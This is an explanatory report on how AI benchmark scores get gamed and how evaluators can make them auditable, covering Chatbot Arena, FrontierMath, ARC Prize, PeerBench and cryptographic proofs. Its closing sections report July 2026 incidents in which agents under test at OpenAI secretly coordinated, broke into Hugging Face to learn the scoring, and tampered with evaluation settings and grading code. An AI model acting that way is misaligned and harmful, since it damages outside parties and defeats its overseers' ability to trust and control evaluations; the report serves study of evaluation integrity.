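The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. LMArena pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. A passage that Willison (2024) quoted that April states that developers "can test their unreleased models anonymously". But the passage does not mention testing many variants at once, and LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers could do this. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but a small developer could easily have missed the chance to enter 27 variants. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 private tests, alongside about 400 public models.

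LMArena accused the researchers of reporting open models' share of the leaderboard as 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Most of this disagreement was about definitions. The lower figure covers fully open-source models, whose developers release material such as training data as well as the weights, and excludes open-weight models such as Llama. In the revised paper, the two groups together make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

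LMArena confirmed that it showed the best models more often and said this made the site more enjoyable to use. The explanation is plausible, but the policy still gave the leading companies more data. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants or the 205 quiet removals. It promised to mark retired models clearly.

### What changed by late 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations, four for redesign and one for add-on disclosure. The last column compares them with the rules in force in late October 2026, which are set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

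| Recommendation | Type | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Redesign | No. Developers get results privately and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Redesign | No. The only limit is the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Redesign | No. Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons |
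| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Redesign | In part. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions |
| List every retired model | Disclosure | Yes. Arena keeps a public list |

By the earlier calculation, the limit of three would reduce the advantage from luck from about 10 points to about 4 at a standard error of 5. It would also narrow the gap in data. If every score were published, a developer could still release its best variant, but readers could see that it was the best of 27 and discount its rating accordingly.

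Arena chose a milder remedy, a warning label. Under the policy LMArena (2025) issued that May, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the model's score was labeled "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. In September the company replaced this with a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release. The new rule covers more models but is vaguer, since it requires only "enough" fresh votes. The tag also does not show how many variants the developer tested.

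Arena went further on the problem that Llama 4 had exposed. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its April 2026 policy, requires a developer that wants a score for a model on the day of an early release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it or suppress the score. These rules make a real change to the evaluation's design, but they apply only after a developer has chosen its candidate model.

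Since July 2025, Arena has also given less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that frequent appearances do not distort the ratings. This largely addresses the statistical complaint about unequal sampling, but it does not correct for a developer's choice of the luckiest variant or deal with the questions that the favoured companies have already collected. Under the October 2026 policy, Arena still shares conversations from private tests with developers to help them improve their models.

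The site became less open about its voting data. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July of that year, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. By April 2026 it offered only "a fraction of the data", though it still said this allowed anyone to audit the rankings. In January 2026, LMArena announced that users had contributed 50 million votes within months and that it had released data on 145,000 battles.

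### A leaderboard with customers

Chatbot Arena began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and its operator is now a large business. The operator started selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) describes the product as detailed performance analysis based on the site's users. In June 2026 the chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced annualised revenue of $100 million in *$100M in eight months* and thanked voters for sustaining "a free and independent platform". *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

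Some of the developers that Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. The research firm Sacra notes that Arena's revenue depends on how actively they test and release models. A strict limit on private variants could reduce that activity, and a duty to publish every score could make developers reluctant to test at all. Neither Singh and colleagues nor these accounts of the company's finances allege that a payment has changed a rating. Commercial income cannot explain the origin of the rules, because LMArena was withholding private scores at least 18 months before it had anything to sell. But that income gives the company a reason to keep the rules, and general rules on evaluators' income would have to address this incentive.

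## Redesigning the evaluation itself

Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena publish every variant's score. Evaluators can also change the rules at several other steps of the pipeline. Each change prevents a particular abuse but has its own drawback.

### Changes to the rules

One option is to hide the test items and entrust them to a custodian, an organisation that stores the items, gives them to models and reports the results. This prevents contamination, at least at first, because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. But the custodian has to show a model the questions to test it, and most commercial models run on their developers' own servers, where the developers could keep a copy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a contest built around grid puzzles called ARC-AGI, therefore distinguishes between two hidden sets of 120 tasks. The organisers have sent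 one set to commercial services and accept that some of it may have leaked. They keep the other fully private and use it for the final contest scores. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptography to keep confidential questions from the developer even during a test. Outsiders still cannot check hidden questions for mistakes, however good the security is.

Replacing some or all of the items on a schedule limits the damage from leaks and removes questions that have become too easy to separate the best models. But evaluators must keep writing new items of similar difficulty, and scores from different rounds become harder to compare. In the invented evaluation described earlier, a model passed 60 of 100 tasks. If it attempted two different random sets of 100 tasks from the same source, the gap between its scores would have a standard error of √2 × 4.9, or 6.9 percentage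 points. A rival tested in a later round would need a lead of nearly 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Replacing only 25 tasks each time reduces this problem because the other 75 appear in both rounds, but those 75 have also had longer to leak.

A developer can still take a hidden, freshly written test many times and publish only its best result. Registering every run before anyone knows the result would reveal this. Before each run, the evaluator records the exact model version, the test, the settings and the rules for counting timeouts and broken tasks in a log that the developer cannot edit. The result is added to the same entry afterwards. If the developer of the invented model had tested five versions and published only the 70.6%, the log would contain four more entries. It would also show whether the developer decided to drop 15 tasks before or after seeing the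 results. A public log can reveal unreleased products to competitors, although the custodian could seal an entry until the product's release. Registration also requires control over the test items, because if they are public, a developer can run the test privately as often as it likes and register only the final run.

A log of runs is of limited use if developers can delete the scores. If withdrawals are banned, the result of every registered run is published, however bad, so a developer that expects a poor result may refuse to take part. MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, runs AILuminate, a test of how often chatbots give hazardous answers, and some providers have refused to take part. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that qualified for the test but have no published grades.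 Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them.

Evaluators can also have different parties write, run and score a test. Someone who does all three can favour a model at any step, even by accident. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen when the test is written. Suppose two models can each solve half of all possible questions, and the test's author keeps only questions that model A solved and model B failed. Model A will look far better despite having equal ability. The paper also describes a related bias in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This selection penalises those five and favours any newcomer. Separating the jobs makes it harder for one party to rig the whole test, but it costs more and leaves more parties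 to blame one another when a score is wrong.

### PeerBench

Wohnig and colleagues combine most of these changes in PeerBench, a scheme modelled on supervised exams such as the American SAT. They want a network of validators to write and check secret tests, which models would take in a sealed computing environment that logs everything. A less ambitious prototype is online.

In the prototype, a contributor with verified credentials submits a test, which consists of questions and a program that scores the answers. The server records a digital fingerprint of the test, which will no longer match if the contributor changes anything later. The test then goes to every registered model, and the contributor stores the answers and calculates the scores. At least three randomly assigned reviewers inspect small samples of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. The test's quality is the average of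 these ratings, weighted by each reviewer's reputation. PeerBench converts it into a weight, *w*:

*w* = max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, ρ/100))

Here ρ is the contributor's reputation, which grows with the total quality of their tests. A model's overall score is the average of its test results, weighted by *w*.

For example, a test of quality 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 has a weight of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.35. A test of quality 0 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 has a weight of 0.6. If a model scores 80% on the first test and 50% on the second, its overall score is (1.35 × 80 + 0.6 × 50) / 1.95, or about 71%, compared with 65% for a plain average. The formula reduces the influence of the mediocre test, but its contributor's reputation still gives it almost half the weight of the good one.

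The prototype holds a fixed number of live tests. When a new one arrives, the server retires a test with zero weight or, if no test has zero weight, the oldest. It then publishes the retired test with its reviews, its scores and every model's answers, and never uses it for scoring again. Anyone can check the published test against its fingerprint and recalculate the scores. If a developer registered 27 variants, the server would eventually publish the answers of all 27.

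The reputation system is less convincing. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings correlate with the consensus, and they can see one another's reviews of the same test. A reviewer can do well by copying the majority, and one who is alone in noticing a flaw loses reputation. The same contributor also writes, runs and scores each test. PeerBench could have separated these jobs, but it relies on reviewers' samples to catch dishonesty. Wohnig and colleagues offer no data on how often the samples would catch it.

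The prototype compromises on timing. The fairest comparison would give all models the same unseen test at the same moment and then discard it, but developers want scores immediately. The prototype prioritizes immediate scoring, so a new model may face questions that its developer's earlier models have already received. Its score is therefore preliminary until the server has retired every test older than the model. Joint tests at fixed intervals, the sealed environment, and deposits that participants would forfeit for misconduct are still only proposals. The prototype currently sends its questions to outside servers.

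### A working scheme

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, already runs hidden tests on leading models and does most of the work itself. According to its announcement, since November 2025 it has recognised scores as verified only if they come from its official process on hidden tasks.

| | PeerBench prototype | ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs and scores the test | The contributor who wrote it, with checks by reviewers | ARC Prize |
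| Which models can enter | Any registered model | Models that ARC Prize selects |
| Protection against leaks | Continuous retirement of tests | Agreements that developers will keep no data, and a new version about once a year |
| When scores appear | Immediately | Within 30 days of the test, or of the model's release if that comes later |
| Penalties | Loss of reputation, then removal | Removal of scores, a public notice and a possible ban |

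ARC Prize limits its own discretion through published rules. Its donors include AI developers, but it does not withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request. Board members and staff with an interest in a developer must stay out of decisions about that developer's models. Three academics review the policy, but not individual results. ARC Prize also bases each score on a single run rather than an average of several, which prevents it from choosing among repeated runs but makes the score noisier.

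The publication rule sets no date for publishing the score of a version that its developer abandons, because the 30-day deadline for an unreleased model starts only at public release. Private variants on Arena also disappeared without published scores. ARC Prize warns developers not to use its tests for repeated tuning, but it sets no numerical limit.

As another safeguard, ARC Prize compares scores on public and hidden tasks. When outsiders submit their own systems for verification on ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the two results differ by no more than 3 percentage points. A much higher public score would suggest that the system had learned the public tasks. The limit is strict for a test of this size. If a system can solve half of such tasks, its score on a random set of 120 has a standard error of 4.6 points, so it could fail the check by chance even if it had not learned the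 public tasks. ARC Prize has closely matched the difficulty of the two sets, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Two kinds of transparency

ARC Prize hides some of its puzzles but publishes its rules, donors and testing software. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make an economic case for this combination. They distinguish item transparency, which is public access to the questions and answers, from procedural transparency, which is public access to the rules, roles, funding and methods. In their model, a system's score *s* is an imperfect signal of its true quality *q*:

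*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*

ξ is a systematic bias, such as score inflation from training on the test, and ε is random noise. *B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well it separates the best systems from one another. If *B* halves, the noise in the scores doubles.

An item adds most to *B* when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best systems can do. They all pass a much easier item and all fail a much harder one, so neither separates them. Each item also has an exposure *z* between 0 and 1, which measures how predictable it has become through leaks or through developers' efforts to optimise for it. An item with an exposure of 0.5 contributes half as much as an unexposed one. Validity changes from one period, *t*, to the next:

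*B*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × *B*ₜ + *A*

Here δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses in each period. It increases with the abilities of the best systems and with exposure. *A* is the validity that renewal adds, which increases with investment, access to expert writers and accountability, *a*. Writing τᵢ for item transparency and τₚ for procedural transparency, the effects on future validity are:

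∂*B*ₜ₊₁/∂τᵢ = −(∂δ/∂*z*) × (∂*z*/∂τᵢ) × *B*ₜ < 0

∂*B*ₜ₊₁/∂τₚ = (∂*A*/∂*a*) × (∂*a*/∂τₚ) > 0

Publishing a benchmark's items increases their exposure, so the benchmark loses validity faster. Published procedures and independence from the companies under test both increase accountability, which improves the benchmark's renewal.

Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each of these effects and do not estimate any of them. The assumption about exposure has some support, since OpenAI found that leading models could recall tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The assumption about accountability is more doubtful. In the model, accountability depends only on procedural transparency and independence, so outsiders who read the questions and find mistakes add nothing to it.

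Hiding a test's items can raise or lower its validity, depending on how much secrecy reduces corrections from critics. If δ and *A* stay constant, validity settles at *A*/δ, where losses equal gains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both are 0.3 for a hidden test, so its validity settles at 1. Publishing the items raises δ to 0.5, and validity falls to 0.6. But if secrecy also shuts out critics whose corrections would have improved the test, *A* might be only 0.15 while the items are hidden. The hidden test's validity would then settle at 0.5, below the public test's 0.6.

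The model also has no term for faulty items, so a hard, unexposed question counts as valuable even if its official answer is wrong. The equations link item transparency only to noisier scores, not to the bias ξ, although the usual complaint about contamination is that it inflates scores.

The paper's data are about the supply of experts and cover more than 1,000 professionals who worked through micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. People doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium over their usual pay that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for those doing the easiest quarter. This fits the claim that people who can write very hard questions are scarce, but it does not test the claims about transparency.

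### FrontierMath

The procedures for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, were disclosed only after a public dispute. Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The problems were unpublished, so contamination seemed unlikely.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. OpenAI owned them and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

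Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It then made the partnership public, but did not explain until its later statement who owned the problems or who could see them. Its contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, but many of them did not know. One of Epoch's contractors complained publicly in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. In reply, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

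The holdout, a set of 50 problems whose solutions no developer would have, was meant to provide evidence where there had been only a promise. If a model did much worse on these than on the other 250 problems, access to the solutions might explain its high score on the latter. But Epoch was still preparing the set when OpenAI announced o3's result. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had given its score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout. Besiroglu had described the set as unseen by OpenAI, but Epoch later said that OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions, and a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

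A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large unfair advantage. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the gap between its scores on those 50 problems and on 250 others has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or 6.7 percentage points. The gap would have to reach about 13 points to stand out clearly from chance, so an advantage of 5 or 10 points would usually go unnoticed.

Scores also depended on who ran the test. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch got about 10% when it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the smaller o3-mini scored 32% when OpenAI ran it and 11% when Epoch did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation, and notes that OpenAI used 180 problems while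 Epoch used 290. The gaps therefore do not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. A single outside evaluator that ran every model on the same problems would remove these differences in testing.

Epoch has since changed some of its practices. It promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsorship and data access from the outset, and its benchmark pages now disclose OpenAI's funding. For Tier 4, an extra set of 50 very hard problems, it made two problems public and withheld both the questions and the solutions of 20 others from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 unpublished problems over two runs. It solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI could see (11%), the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had benefited from its access. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small benefit,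 but withholding problems provided some evidence on the question, which disclosing the funding could not have done. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

### Criticism, power and money

FrontierMath also supports the most serious objection to hidden tests, which is that outside critics can't examine them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June, Epoch had corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). The benchmark had been in use for about 18 months, and outsiders could inspect only 12 of its problems. Public tests contain many errors too, as Terminal-Bench 2.0 did, but anyone can look for them.

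AILuminate is even harder to challenge. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts in each language and a private scoring model. A developer receives only a report of its grades and cannot review the prompts its system failed. If its official grade differs greatly from its practice test result, it can contact MLCommons, which will help find the reason. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the practice prompts. This stops developers from advertising scores on prompts they might have trained on, but it also stops critics from using practice results to dispute a grade in public.

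Wohnig and colleagues propose publishing statistics on each test's topics and difficulty while it is in use, and all its items once it is retired. This is a good compromise if tests are retired quickly. If the items stay hidden for years, buyers and regulators may rely on a faulty score long before anyone outside can question it. A test's custodian could allow earlier scrutiny by letting a few outside experts inspect the live items in confidence.

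Hidden tests also give power to whoever holds them. Esposito and Zhang point out that a custodian can favour a company without altering any score, by choosing which abilities to test and when to retire unfavourable items. Companies gain more from influencing these choices as more money and regulation depend on the scores. ARC Prize has this kind of discretion over who takes part. Its verified leaderboard generally requires commercial services to earn more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that companies with many customers have less reason to optimise for one benchmark. The rule may well discourage gaming, but it also shuts out small companies, which must use an unverified leaderboard or release their systems as open source and hope to be selected. PeerBench is meant to admit any genuine team that pays for the computing. It is also meant to spread power across an examination board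 with rotating members from several institutions, though the prototype does not yet have one.

Renewal is expensive because the items must get harder as models improve. Esposito and Zhang assume that an item's cost rises ever faster with its difficulty. They add that a private producer pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, since regulators, buyers and researchers all use the scores. The producer will therefore spend less on renewal than would be best for society. They recommend public funding. Wohnig and colleagues suggest combining public money with submission fees and having an existing body, such as NIST or MLCommons, act as host.

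A test can use old, public questions if there are no known answers for developers to train models on. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 published mathematics problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each model has one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours, and must produce a proof that the program Lean can check. The best score in the paper was 3%, by GPT-6 Astra. The supply of unsolved problems will shrink, and later models can learn any published solutions. Epoch AI already lists 17 of the 68 as solved. The method also works only where a computer can verify an answer that nobody knows in advance, which excludes most questions in medicine or law.

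### Matching remedies to failures

The table below assumes that developers and evaluators keep honest records. A false record can undermine both disclosure and redesign unless someone can check it.

| Failure | Effect of disclosure | Effect of redesign | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score leaves out some tasks | Readers can recalculate it | A rule set in advance fixes which tasks count | Disclosure suffices |
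| A score has no margin of error | Readers can estimate one from the number of tasks and runs | More runs reduce the noise | Disclosure suffices |
| A developer publishes only its best variant | Readers do not learn of variants that the developer leaves out | Registration and a ban on withdrawals reveal every official run | Redesign needed |
| A developer trains on the test | Readers must trust its denial | Hidden items and renewal make this harder | Redesign needed |
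| A developer tunes the settings for its own model | Readers see the settings but not how rivals would have scored with similar care | One outside party runs every model under common rules | Redesign needed |
| A funder can see the items | Readers know to be cautious | A holdout can reveal a large advantage | Redesign needed |
| Hidden items contain mistakes | Published procedures do not reveal them | Confidential outside review and release of retired items expose some | Redesign needed |
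| A developer refuses to take the test | Readers learn who is missing | A ban on withdrawals may cause more refusals | Neither works |
| The test measures the wrong ability | Expert readers may notice | New hidden items of the same kind repeat the mistake | Neither works |

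## Auditability and proof that a score is real

Disclosure, hidden items and registration all depend on records, and whoever keeps a record can falsify it. In the hypothetical evaluation used so far, a model passes 60 of 100 programming tasks. A buyer might ask whether the developer's team would get that result again, whether another team would, whether any evidence of the original run survives, and whether that evidence should convince someone who does not trust the developer.

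### Four properties

A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again under the same conditions, and reproducible if another team can also get it. If a developer runs a test three times with its own scaffold and counts 60, 61 and 59 passes, but an outside team that has to build its own scaffold counts only 45, the result is repeatable but not reproducible. OpenAI's and Epoch AI's conflicting FrontierMath scores for o3-mini are a real example.

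A reported result is auditable if a qualified outsider can check, from preserved evidence, that it came from the stated test on the stated model. A score can be reproducible without being auditable. Suppose a developer reports 60 passes and publishes its scaffold, and outsiders get 60 passes too. If the developer has deleted the model's answers, nobody can tell whether the original 60 was the best of five runs, or was estimated from ten tasks and happened to be right.

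If the developer kept the answers, an auditor can score them again and confirm the 60 passes. That makes the result auditable, but the auditor still has to trust that the model wrote those answers. Someone at the company could have corrected the wrong ones by hand or had a stronger model write the answers. A verifiable result comes with evidence that the evaluator could not have forged, such as a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote each answer.

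A result can be auditable without being repeatable. Even if the developer has withdrawn the model, or the model's behavior varies too much between runs, an auditor can still examine the records of the original run. Auditing can also cost less than reproduction, since the auditor can check a sample of the answers without paying to run the whole test again.

### What an auditor needs

| Evidence | What an auditor could check in the invented evaluation |
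|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the developer tested the model it sells or a special variant |
| Test items | Whether the model attempted the standard 100 tasks |
| Settings | Whether every task had the stated one-hour limit |
| Raw outputs | Whether the 60 passes are real, and what the model was doing during the 10 timeouts |
| Scoring code | Whether the same outputs produce the same score |
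| Every run, including abandoned ones | Whether 60 was a typical result or the best of several |
| Log of changes | Whether the team dropped 15 tasks before or after it saw the results |

Missing runs are the hardest gap to notice, because the file for one run looks complete even if the developer has deleted four others. A second record, such as a cloud company's bill for computing time, can expose them. If the bill covers 500 attempts at a task and the file contains only 100, the developer has to explain the other 400.

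### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash makes it easy to detect changes to a file. It is a short string that a standard program calculates from the file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and it is impractical to find two different files that share one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the letter A into 64 characters that begin 559aead0, and the letter B into 64 that begin df7e70e5. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but their SHA-256 hash is also 64 characters long and changes if anyone alters a single weight.

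Hashes also let people prove that they decided something in advance. Suppose the correct answer to a secret test question is B. The test's custodian publishes the hash of B before the test and reveals the answer afterwards, and anyone can check that the two match. But a developer could cheat by hashing A, B, C and D and seeing which hash matches the published one. The custodian therefore adds a long random string to the answer before hashing it, and reveals both later. The published hash is then a commitment, which hides the answer until the custodian reveals it and prevents the custodian from changing it in the meantime.

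An evaluator could commit to a rule for timeouts in the same way. But a dishonest evaluator can commit to two opposite rules and later reveal only the convenient one, so the commitments have to go into a public log that shows how many there are. A more basic weakness is that a hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody hashed it. If the developer invented the model's answers, their hash will still match. An auditor who does not trust the developer needs evidence of how the answers were produced.

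### Running the test in sealed hardware

One source of such evidence is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts the environment's memory and stops even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run AI tests in one:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test items and the scoring code.
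2. The sealed environment starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement that identifies the software and the key, using a secret that nobody can extract from it.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts its model for the sealed environment, the auditor does the same with the test, and neither can read the other's files.
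4. The environment runs the test and calculates one overall score.
5. The chip signs an attestation, which is technical evidence that a particular program ran on particular inputs. It ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the items, and goes into a public log.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors, which limited it to a small model, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment, $2.61 on the same number of unsealed processor cores, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. Sealing roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining gap came from not using a graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but that ratio is for the unsealed processors. By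 the paper's own prices, the sealed test cost about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support sealing.

Compression causes a further problem because the system can certify that a developer made the compressed model from the uncompressed one, but not that the two perform equally well. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, although they also differed in how much text they could handle at once.

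Only people who trust the maker of the hardware can verify the result. In the prototype, that maker was Amazon, which also develops AI models. The paper cites several published attacks on this kind of hardware. Running the test on several manufacturers' chips would make a false score harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the test. The environment also releases only an overall score, which protects the questions but leaves an auditor with no raw outputs to examine.

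### Proof without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It can show that a model with certain secret weights produced a certain reply, without requiring anyone to trust a chip.

An outsider could check this directly by repeating the billions of multiplications behind the reply, but that would require the weights. Proof systems rely instead on random checks, which can expose a wrong calculation at a fraction of the cost of repeating it. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a simple example in 1977. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. The checker picks a column of random numbers, *r*, and tests whether

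A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

If C is correct, the two sides always agree. If one entry in C is wrong, they differ unless the random number that multiplies that entry is zero. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the check takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion to calculate the product the ordinary way.

In Freivalds's check, the checker sees all the numbers. A zero-knowledge system applies related checks to numbers that the prover has committed to but keeps hidden, so the checker learns only whether the equations hold. The most convenient type, the zkSNARK, produces a short proof that anyone can check later without contacting the prover. The prover takes the "random" numbers for these checks from a hash of its commitments, so it cannot choose numbers that would hide an error.

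*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to test scores. It combined proofs of a model's outputs on a public set of inputs into a certificate that the model, with fixed, secret weights, had reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness. The computation required was a serious obstacle for large models. In May 2026, *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's summary of a talk on the subject, still put the usual overhead at more than 1,000 times the computation needed to run the model.

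Such proofs now take far less computation. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from universities and the cryptography company StarkWare. A model's provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that this takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The provider can then issue a proof for each reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for any one token, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on a single graphics chip. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds without the weights or a graphics chip.

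Proving a reply with FlashProve still takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as generating it. But Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only previous system to prove a reply from this model needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At that speed, proving a test of 100 questions at 1,024 tokens each would take about 61 days. FlashProve would need about 16 minutes, and a customer could check all the proofs in half an hour.

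Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports a limit of 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, but many important tests are much longer. For example, Epoch AI gives a model 2 million tokens of fresh text for a single task on SWE-bench Verified.

The proofs also depend on correct software. FlashProve's developers stated its main security guarantees in a form that the program Lean can check, and wrote one of its two checking programs in Lean as a reference. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally checked. A mistake in it could leak information about the weights or make honest proofs fail, but a correct checking program would still reject a false claim.

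### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither sealed hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that a test is good. A certificate for 60 passes in the invented evaluation would still be valid even though five of the 100 tasks are broken. If the approved scoring code left out timeouts and broken tasks, the certificate would confirm a score of 70.6%. The certificate would not show whether the developer had trained the model on the tasks, or whether it had certified four worse runs and not published them.

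A certificate for a test also does not prove that customers get the tested model, since a developer could test one model and sell another. Both systems address this by extending the proof to customers' replies. With Attestable Audits, a second sealed environment loads only a model whose hash matches the tested one, and it signs each reply. With FlashProve, the evaluator and the customer can each check their replies against the same published commitment. The developer then has extra overhead in everyday service as well as in the test, and it needs a new test whenever it updates the model.

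Spot checks would take less computation than proving every reply. FlashProve can produce its proofs after the model has replied, so customers could pick replies at random and ask for proofs of only those. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of its replies, the chance that 50 random checks would all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even then, a commitment to the weights identifies only the model, not the scaffold, which can change a score considerably.

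### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked another company and then interfered with OpenAI's own evaluation systems. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which make up an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

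The agents had found a way to produce passing answers without completing their tasks, but they held back because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check, so the answers would have passed. Sealed hardware or a zero-knowledge proof could then have certified a worthless score.

The interference with OpenAI's own systems peaked on 19 July. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The systems under test could therefore reach two of the seven kinds of evidence in the table, the settings and the scoring code.

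OpenAI had extensive records of its agents' actions but was slow to use them. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

### Reconstructing the attack

Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. Their main records were a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

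The investigators checked the two records against each other by picking 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators revised their report substantially.

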